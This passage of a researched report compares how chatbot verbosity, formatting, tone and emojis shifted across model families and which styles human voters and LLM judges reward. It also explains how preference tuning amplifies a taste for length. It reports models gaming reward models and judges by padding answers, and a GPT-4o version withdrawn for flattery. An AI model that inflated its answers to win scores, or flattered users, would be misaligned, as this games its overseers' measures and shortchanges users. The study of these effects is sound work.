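The 95% intervals extend by up to about 0.09 on either side for verbosity, and by only 0.02 or 0.03 for emojis.

The increase in formatting is clearest in Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less bold type than GPT-4o, and Sonnet 4.5 used more. The low starting point fits the sparse formatting that Sun and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last model in the series is an Opus rather than a Sonnet, but that can't explain the rise in bold, because nearly all of it happened earlier. Length doesn't fully explain the rise either. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7 have the same verbosity score, 0.09, but between them the score for bold rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and the score for structured formatting rose from 0.05 to 0.30. Numbered lists are an exception to the trend, since all four Claude models used them less than GPT-4o did, with scores between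 −0.22 and −0.29.

Gemini's formatting scores started high and stayed high. Its score for bold hardly changed, and its score for structured formatting fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Because the score has a ceiling, Gemini's use of bold may have changed more than the score shows.

ChatGPT's answers became longer and more formatted, then shorter and plainer. GPT-5-Chat used far more bold, somewhat more structure and more words than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1-Chat then dropped well below GPT-4o on all three. Its verbosity score of −0.85 means the judge found GPT-4o's answer wordier on at least 85% of prompts. GPT-5.3-Chat recovered a little of the length and formatting but remained much plainer than GPT-4o. Part of the fall in formatting probably follows from the fall in length, because a short answer needs fewer headers and has fewer phrases to put in bold. The strength scores can't show how much of the fall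 this explains.

On YapBench's prompts, GPT-5.1 instead had slightly more excess length than GPT-5. But Findeis and colleagues tested the "Chat" models used in ChatGPT and gave them ordinary requests, while YapBench's questions need only a few words. In both studies, Gemini 3 Pro wrote less than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The three families did not converge on formatting. From each family's first model to its latest, the gap between the highest and lowest family went from 1.13 to 1.11 for bold, from 0.91 to 0.97 for structured formatting, and from 1.00 to 1.17 for verbosity. Their order did change, with ChatGPT replacing Claude as the plainest.

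ChatGPT was also the least stable family overall. For each of the 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family, leaving out GPT-4o. These differences averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the three ChatGPT models were released closer together.

### Enthusiasm and compliments

Tone did converge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for complimenting the user's question or prompt, which means it did this more than GPT-4o on over half of all prompts. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored −0.03. GPT-5-Chat scored 0.20 and GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.10. Claude stayed close to GPT-4o throughout. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring families shrank from 0.62 for the first models to 0.04 for the latest.

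Enthusiasm changed in a similar way but by less, with the gap narrowing from 0.44 to 0.17. Gemini's score fell from 0.36 to 0.01, then rose to 0.12. Differences between two assistants can be far larger than any in the table: the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena scored 0.95 for enthusiasm against its public version.

Gemini's friendliness score fell from 0.48 to −0.10 as its compliments declined. ChatGPT's recovered from −0.18 in GPT-5.1-Chat to 0.14 in GPT-5.3-Chat while compliments stayed at zero, so assistants can evidently be friendly without praising the question. ChatGPT's score for ending with a follow-up question fell from 0.46 in GPT-5-Chat to 0.07, then rose to 0.16, while Claude's rose from −0.03 to 0.23. The Gemini models asked such questions less often than GPT-4o did.

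The latest part of this record does not support the common complaint that assistants keep getting more effusive. The complaint does fit Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat well, and it may fit the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in early 2025, which the study did not include. OpenAI withdrew one of those versions, from April, because it was too flattering.

### A second judge

A Gemini model produced all these scores, including those for other Gemini models. Findeis and colleagues therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same 4,971 pairs. If a judge scores its own family too favourably or inaccurately, switching judges should change the results.

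Both judges found the large formatting differences. They scored the three Gemini models between 0.65 and 0.71 for bold type. They put GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat far below GPT-4o, and Haiku lower still (−0.64 and −0.54). Both gave GPT-5.1-Chat a verbosity score of −0.85. Across all traits, when both judges found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time.

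Smaller differences are less reliable. Haiku also found that Claude's use of bold had increased, but its scores rose from −0.18 to 0.48, while the Gemini judge's rose from −0.42 to 0.34. To see whether such gaps depend on model family, the researchers subtract Haiku's score from the Gemini judge's for each model, average the results within each family, and compare that average with the one for the OpenAI models, which are related to neither judge. For bold type, the average gap is −0.14 for Claude and 0.11 for OpenAI. The contrast of about −0.25 means that, relative to the Gemini judge, Haiku saw more bold in Claude's answers and less in OpenAI's. Across all 40 traits, the contrasts averaged close to zero because positive and negative ones cancelled out, but their typical size was around 0.1 and the largest was 0.54.

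Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge model favors models from its own family or interprets a trait in a way that happens to favor them. Counting asterisks with a program would avoid this uncertainty for bold type.

The choice of judge matters most for tone. Haiku's scores also showed a fall in compliments, with Gemini going from 0.49 to 0.14 and GPT-5-Chat's 0.26 disappearing in its successors. Enthusiasm converged under both judges, but at a higher level under Haiku, which gave the latest Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models 0.20, 0.17 and 0.27, compared with 0.06, −0.05 and 0.12 from the Gemini judge. Whether the newest assistants are more enthusiastic than GPT-4o was in late 2024 therefore depends on which judge is used.

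The two judges disagreed widely on some other traits. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro much more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while Haiku rated it less polite (−0.22). For casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 with one judge and 0.63 with the other. After seeing that result, the researchers removed casual language from their main chart.

To check the Gemini judge, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers for ten traits without seeing its choices, but the ten did not include enthusiasm, compliments, emojis or bold type. Where humans and the judge both thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting. The wording of a trait also affected how often the judge picked an answer at all. In a separate set of 10,000 arena pairs, it named one answer as "more verbose" in 96% of cases, but one as "more concise" in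 only 47%.

### Emojis

The emoji scores run from −0.03 to 0.08, with GPT-5-Chat the highest. On 500 prompts, a score of 0.08 means that the prompts where it used more emojis than GPT-4o outnumbered those where it used fewer by about 40. With Haiku as the judge, the same model scored 0.14, the largest emoji score from either judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most effusive model in the table, used slightly fewer emojis than GPT-4o.

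The scores are small mainly because the two answers in a pair seldom differ in emojis. The judge found a difference in only 2% of the 10,000 arena pairs from the summer of 2024, and a trait that applies to 2% of pairs can't have a strength above 0.02. A rare trait can still be very noticeable when it appears, so a low score doesn't mean that users failed to notice the emojis.

The timing of the study matters more, because its series has no OpenAI model between November 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's emoji use at least twice in that period. An OpenAI release note from early 2025, reproduced by the app-tracking site Devicebase, describes GPT-4o as "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", perhaps particularly when the user writes with emojis. OpenAI announced another update in late March, and Willison (2025) quotes "Fewer emojis" from its list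 of changes in *27th March 2025*. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a forum post that summarises OpenAI's fuller note, also lists fewer levels of markdown and more concise replies. The notes give no counts, so it is unknown how much emoji use rose and then fell.

According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Washington Post found at least one emoji in 70% of the ChatGPT messages it analysed, and a green check mark in about a third. These figures are much higher than the small scores above but need not contradict them. The Post counted messages with any emoji, whereas strength measures a difference from GPT-4o, which is zero if both models use emojis equally. The chats probably differ as well. Arena visitors often type a single test question, while people who chat casually and use emojis tend to get more of them back, if OpenAI's description of its update is right. Without the same count for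 earlier months, the 70% figure doesn't show whether emoji use increased.

In January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Users can also choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use in a menu, so two people who send the same message to the same model may now get answers that differ in warmth and number of emojis.

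## Which styles do voters and automatic judges reward?

Human voters and LLM judges both tend to prefer the longer answer. On Chatbot Arena, an answer longer than its rival by a typical margin wins about 56% of votes when the two models are otherwise equal. Lists, headers and bold type add little beyond that, an enthusiastic tone helps slightly, and emojis make almost no difference. These preferences are mild, but preference tuning can amplify them. It's unclear how much voters and judges are rewarding length itself and how much they are rewarding the extra content that usually comes with it.

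### Adding style to the leaderboard's formula

The Bradley–Terry formula explains each vote by the difference between two models' scores. In August 2024, LMSYS added four terms for the style of the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The *z* terms compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of list items, headers and bold phrases. The regression estimates the coefficients γ together with a score for each model. The length coefficient is positive only if longer answers win more often than the models' scores alone would predict, so a strong model that happens to be wordy doesn't by itself make it positive.

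Each *z* starts as a relative difference, (*f_A* − *f_B*) / (*f_A* + *f_B*), where *f* is the length or the count. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The result is then put on a common scale. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same method in a smaller arena of its own, explains that this means dividing by the standard deviation across all battles. A coefficient therefore gives the effect of a relative difference one standard deviation in an answer's favor. If the standard deviation for length were a third, for example, that answer would be twice as long as its rival.

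For length, the coefficient is 0.249. Between two equal models, the longer answer's chance of winning is then

$$\sigma(0.249) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}} \approx 0.56$$

The leaderboard multiplies scores by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, to get its familiar ratings, so this advantage is worth about 43 rating points. The same conversion works for the other features:

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate | Rating points | Coefficient without length |
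|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.056 |

An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four would win about 58% of the time. That advantage is too small to make up for a much weaker model, but it can considerably change the order of models with similar scores. When LMSYS adjusted for style, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first. According to Huang and colleagues, the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

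### Does formatting matter apart from length?

The last column of the table gives the regression results without length. Lists then appear to matter more than three times as much, because answers with many list items tend to be long and the regression attributes the effect of length to the lists. The length coefficient changes much less when the formatting terms are added, from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the markdown effects were secondary.

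Formatting affects votes more in some other arenas. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the results in two rounds in October 2026. The coefficient for list items was 0.294 in the first round and 0.222 in the second, enough to win about 57% and 56% of votes. The coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first round, with an interval that included zero, and 0.394 in the second. These estimates, from 795 and 1,096 votes, are rough. The coefficient for bold type, for example, fell from 0.223 to about zero between rounds.

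A French arena has far more data. Compar:IA, run by the French government, lets visitors compare two anonymous models much as Chatbot Arena does. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of its votes, counting only the text visible when each person voted. They report how much a difference of one standard deviation changes the odds of winning:

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
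|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

In the fullest version of the regression, length adds 8.3% to the odds of winning, less than bold type does. These effects are smaller than they look, because an 11% increase in odds raises a 50% chance of winning only to 52.6%. The percentages also can't be compared directly with LMSYS's coefficients, since Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference between two answers and LMSYS standardises the relative difference. But in the French data, as in LMSYS's, the features' effects overlap. All four features lose more than half their apparent effect when the others are added to the regression, and lists lose nearly all of it, so the first column doesn't measure what headers or bullets do on their own.

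Variety of vocabulary had a larger effect than any of these features. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which barely depends on an answer's total length. Answers one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning. LMSYS's regression did not include vocabulary variety. Some of the apparent preference for markdown or length may therefore be a preference for other qualities of the writing that no one has yet measured.

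Formatting probably matters most when the answers otherwise differ little. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on chats about images, found that adjusting for style had a large effect on rankings for image captions. It suggests that users may choose by style because both models often describe the picture reasonably well. In the French arena, the advantage of bold type was much smaller in conversations with several turns. Bold type is visible at a glance, and people who keep talking may come to judge the answers on other grounds. But users choose whether to continue, so conversations with several turns may also differ from single-turn ones in other ways.

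### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone to the Chatbot Arena regression. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. They also counted emojis.

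| Term | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Voters favoured warmth over neutrality, but the coefficients are small compared with the one for length in the same regression (0.2381). When the regression includes length and formatting, all the positive and neutral coefficients move closer to zero, and the very positive one shrinks by about a third. Part of the apparent advantage of enthusiastic answers must therefore have come from their being longer or more heavily formatted.

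Chen and colleagues also give simple win rates, which make tone look much more important than their regression does. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, both expressive models, fell in the rankings after the adjustment, while the calmer Claude 3.7 rose. A win by an enthusiastic and otherwise strong model counts fully towards the 64%, even if the voter cared only about the content. The regression is the better guide to the effect of tone, though it can't remove every difference in quality.

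Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask for rudeness, with requests such as "Roast me". The preferred tone depends on the request more obviously than the preferred length does, and an average over all prompts hides this.

Emojis had almost no effect on votes in Chatbot Arena. Their coefficient, −0.0039, is worth less than one rating point. The French estimate is slightly positive, at 3.3% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into a 50.8% to 49.2% split. Neither result suggests that voters much like emojis in themselves.

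There is less evidence that voters reward flattery. In a personal blog post, *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) used eleven simple text features to predict the winners of about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Word count was the best predictor, followed by bold type and paragraph structure. A sycophancy score had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.72). Simple text features can miss unusually phrased compliments, so this is weak evidence that voters are indifferent to praise, but it does suggest that stock compliments don't reliably win votes.

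### Experts, casual users and LLM judges

Findeis and colleagues applied their strength score to people's votes as well as to models. For votes, a score of 0.16 means that voters favoured the answer with more of a trait by a margin of about 16 votes in every 100. In 10,000 English-language votes from Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024, voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Factual correctness scored 0.11, and more examples and more confident statements scored 0.10 each. Voters disfavoured conciseness (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07) and admissions of uncertainty (−0.05).

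Neither enthusiasm nor emoji use was among the five most favoured traits, so neither scored above 0.10. This fits the regression, in which tone and emojis came far behind length.

The score of 0.11 for correctness is less reliable than the 0.17 for layout, so the gap between them doesn't show that voters care more about layout than about truth. A Gemini model decided which answer in each pair was more factually correct, and in the researchers' check its choices matched the human labels only 64% of the time, compared with 89% for structured formatting. Errors in the labels pull a score towards zero, so voters may well have rewarded correctness more than 0.11 implies. The model also tended to call the longer, better-structured answer the more correct one. Findeis and colleagues think such answers often are more correct, but that the model may exaggerate the link.

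To compare different kinds of annotator, Findeis and colleagues used MultiPref, a collection in which two experts, two other people and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs:

| Trait | Experts | Other people | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
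| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all preferred the wordier, more structured answer. The preference was weakest among the experts and strongest in GPT-4 Turbo, which was only slightly ahead of the non-experts on verbosity but further ahead on formatting. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model and the non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than the experts do. The model's scores may also be high because a language model labelled the traits, and two models may respond to the same features of a text.

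Scores vary much less between annotators than between collections. Even the experts' score for verbosity is nearly twice the 0.16 from Chatbot Arena. The two collections use different prompts and models, which evidently affect the strength of the preference more than the annotator's expertise does. In a third collection, PRISM, which covers controversial and value-laden topics, people also favoured verbosity and confidence, but they preferred more polite and less casual language than arena voters did. A developer who trains on one such collection gets the preferences specific to it rather than those of people in general.

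The data company Scale AI runs a panel with quite different users. The company interrupts people during ordinary chats and asks them to compare the next reply from their current model with one from a rival. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, so hobbyists don't dominate the results. Most prompts were everyday questions, chat or requests for text, and only 12.4% involved coding. Of the participants, 89% had been to college and the median age was 31, so the panel isn't a cross-section of the public.

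These users liked longer answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%; the rest were presumably ties. A gap of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, is extreme, and the percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers. But Scale AI also ran a regression that included model scores, and preference still rose with length and richer formatting. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned text without markdown, gained points when Scale AI adjusted for formatting.

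These are average preferences, and individuals may differ. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, built a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. On average, these personal rankings had a correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley–Terry and 0.43 using Elo. They conclude that a single ranking suits few people. But much of the disagreement could be noise, because these users asked an average of 59 different questions each, spread over as many as 20 models, which leaves only a handful of votes per model. The two formulas also give very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the personal rankings are unstable. The study doesn't test whether some of these people consistently prefer short answers.

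### How far an instruction about length can move a judge

Developers often use an LLM judge because it is much cheaper than a panel of people. AlpacaEval, the test whose answer lengths showed the jump between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, uses one. Its judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change that score. They ran the same models three times: with no special instruction, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information.

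| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41 points higher when a sentence in the prompt asked for detail than when it asked for brevity. Asking for detail also put Claude 2.1 ahead of GPT-4, which it had only equalled before. For GPT-4 Turbo, asking for brevity lowered the win rate about twice as much as asking for detail raised it. Unlike the arena regressions, this is an experiment in which the model stays the same and only the instruction changes. It still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model that tries to be brief also leaves things out.

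To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms represent the general quality of the model and the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction *x*. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large gap in length counts little more than a large one. After the regression is fitted, setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

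The correction removes most of the swing. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores become 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. More of the swing remains for weaker models. When told to give detail, Claude 2.1 still rises from 25.3% to 30.3%, and GPT-4 from 30.2% to 33.8%. The correction also raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, that improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

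That increase is informative because the arena ranking they compared against comes from voters who also like long answers. If the judge had liked length exactly as much as the voters did, removing its preference should have made the two rankings agree less. Most likely, the judge liked length more than the voters did. MultiPref suggests the same about GPT-4 Turbo, but there the difference from non-experts is tiny. The gap may be wider on AlpacaEval because its leaderboard includes unusually wordy models. Dubois and colleagues originally did not correct for length because they thought people had similar biases, but they added a correction after seeing how far models could exploit the judge's preference.

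### Are longer answers simply better?

A longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted, such as a step that a shorter answer leaves out, a useful example or the working that leads to a correct result. In those cases, calling the preference for length a bias is wrong, and adjusting for length penalises good answers. LMSYS acknowledges this problem in its observational study, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

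Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* includes correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

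They then altered GPT-4's answers and had a GPT-4 judge compare them with ordinary ones. Answers made of the same text pasted three times lost more often than they won, so the judge was not simply counting words. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. When they asked GPT-4 only to be more detailed or more concise, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the concise answers lost to them.

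A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. When Dubois and colleagues told the same version of GPT-4 only to give as much detail as possible, it reached 64%. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ in other ways, but it suggests that the judge's choices depend partly on what the extra words contain.

This evidence rules out the crudest form of length bias, but it doesn't show that the longer answers served users better. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the user needed it. The size of Jupiter and its Great Red Spot are relevant information about the planet, but the user had asked only for its name. The main comparisons also relied on a model's judgement. In an example from Hu and colleagues' paper, about whether a tweet is offensive, the GPT-4 judge chose a very long answer, while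 people chose the shorter one.

Another test is to compare models of about equal ability. If length wins votes only because better models write more, it should stop mattering when neither model is better. Liu found that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 in mismatched contests to 0.14 in close ones, while paragraphs and bullet points became more useful for predicting the winner. Much of the raw advantage of length therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. In close contests, the style features ranked a random win above a random loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to support Liu's further claim that formatting decides the winner between top models. The models' identities did worse, at 53%, but this was to be expected because Liu had selected contests between models with nearly equal records.

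This objection doesn't apply to the LMSYS length coefficient, because the regression already includes a score for every model. But the regression can't rule out that the same model's longer answers are also its better ones. Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that users may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression missed some other factor. Slow answers may have been better in ways that the model scores didn't capture, and the same could be true of long ones.

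Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether removing the influence of length and formatting from the French arena's ranking brought it closer to independent tests of ability. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. If length and formatting were mere decoration, the adjustment should have helped. This doesn't prove that the style was worth having, because benchmarks miss much of what makes an answer useful. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, because the difference shows how much a model's place depends on presentation.

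A more decisive test would show voters randomly assigned versions of the same content, at different lengths and with or without markdown. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials of this kind.

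## How does preference tuning turn a mild taste into a habit?

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November, it listed being "often excessively verbose" among the model's limitations. It blamed the comparisons used in training, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving.

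People's taste for longer answers is too weak to explain much by itself. On Chatbot Arena, the longer answer wins only about 56% of votes when the models are otherwise equal. Yet in experiments with open models, preference tuning has doubled the length of answers, even when the preferred answers in the training data were only 5 to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Tuning amplifies the taste because the reward model learns to use length as a proxy for quality. The optimiser then makes answers longer, since that is easier than making them better.

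### How length gets into the reward model

In the comparisons used for preference tuning, the preferred answers are usually only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two widely used collections. In Anthropic's collection of conversations, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a collection of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

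*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three other collections. WebGPT records people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, and the worse one came from a prompt that asked for something unhelpful. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

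The researchers trained a reward model on each collection, then used it to score eight answers to each prompt. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers but the highest correlation, so the strength of the preference in the data can't fully explain how closely a reward model's scores follow length.

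A better explanation is that reward models learn length more easily than quality from these comparisons. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair throughout training. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero, so it barely distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. Among the pairs it ranked confidently, the longer answer had usually won when the model was right, and the shorter one when it was wrong. A small set of easy examples had apparently taught it to favor longer answers in general.

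The researchers also balanced the WebGPT data, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation with length disappeared, but the new reward model identified the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop suggests that much of what the first model had learned was to favor longer answers, although the second model also had less data to learn from. On RLCD, balancing hardly helped, and the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

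Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging several reward models reduced how much the model being trained exploited their errors, but did not end it, because the reward models all made similar mistakes.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A simple calculation shows how the optimiser amplifies a small bias. Suppose that the reward for an answer is

$$r = q + 0.25\,\ell$$

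where *q* is its quality and ℓ its length. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, so longer answers are no better on average. If someone compares two such answers and picks the one with the higher reward, it will be the longer one about 58% of the time, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found in their data.

Now let the model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The largest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between length and reward is 0.25 divided by the standard deviation of the reward, so the expected length of the chosen answer is

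$$1.766 \times \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25^2}} \approx 0.43$$

standard deviations above average. If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, the chosen answer is 43 words longer than a typical one. A developer can train the model to write answers like the chosen ones and then repeat the process. If the spread of lengths stays the same, five rounds add more than 200 words.

Each round also raises quality by 1.71 standard deviations, four times as much as length. But the model's 16 answers may become about equally good. If the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.25 on the original scale, choosing the best answer raises length by 1.25 and quality by only 0.31. The reward formula is the same, but the answers now differ mainly in length. This is probably common, since a model can add another paragraph to almost any answer, even when it can't improve the content.

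Reinforcement learning can go further than choosing among 16 answers. Its usual objective, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a short or a long version of an answer, and the reward model has learned the arena voters' taste exactly. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward 0.249 higher for the long version. After tuning, the model writes the long version with probability

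$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249/\beta}}$$

When β is 1, this is 56%, so the model's behaviour matches the voters' taste. When β is 0.1, it is 92%, and when β is 0.05, it is over 99%. Singhal and colleagues mostly used 0.04, and Park and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 0.5. The percentages are only illustrative, because real training stops before it reaches the exact solution and reward scores are not always on the scale that this example assumes. But they show that the tuned model can exaggerate people's taste even when the reward model doesn't, because a model gets the highest score by nearly always using the style that a small majority prefers.

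### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal and colleagues tested this with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They started with fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B and trained them with the reward models described above. They then sorted the answers into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. Any improvement within a group can't come from longer answers. The table shows what share of the total gain in reward this was, along with the average lengths:

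| Collection | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, all but 2% of the improvement in the score came from writing longer answers. The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was still only 15%. Stack's share was higher, possibly because its answers were already close to the length limit, so training had little room to lengthen them.

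They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length. The reward is highest at a target length *L* and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length won 56% of the comparisons, and the one trained with the real reward model won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference comparisons.

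The judges may have liked long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training must have changed something besides length. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and their win rate fell to 53%.

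In their printed examples, tuning made one answer needlessly long and corrected another. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. After PPO with the learned reward, it wrote seven sentences covering discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options were wrong.

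### Length growth under direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so it might seem less open to this kind of exploitation. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π_ref is the model before tuning, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to its starting probability, than the rejected answer does. The quantity *h* plays the part of a reward, and Park and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

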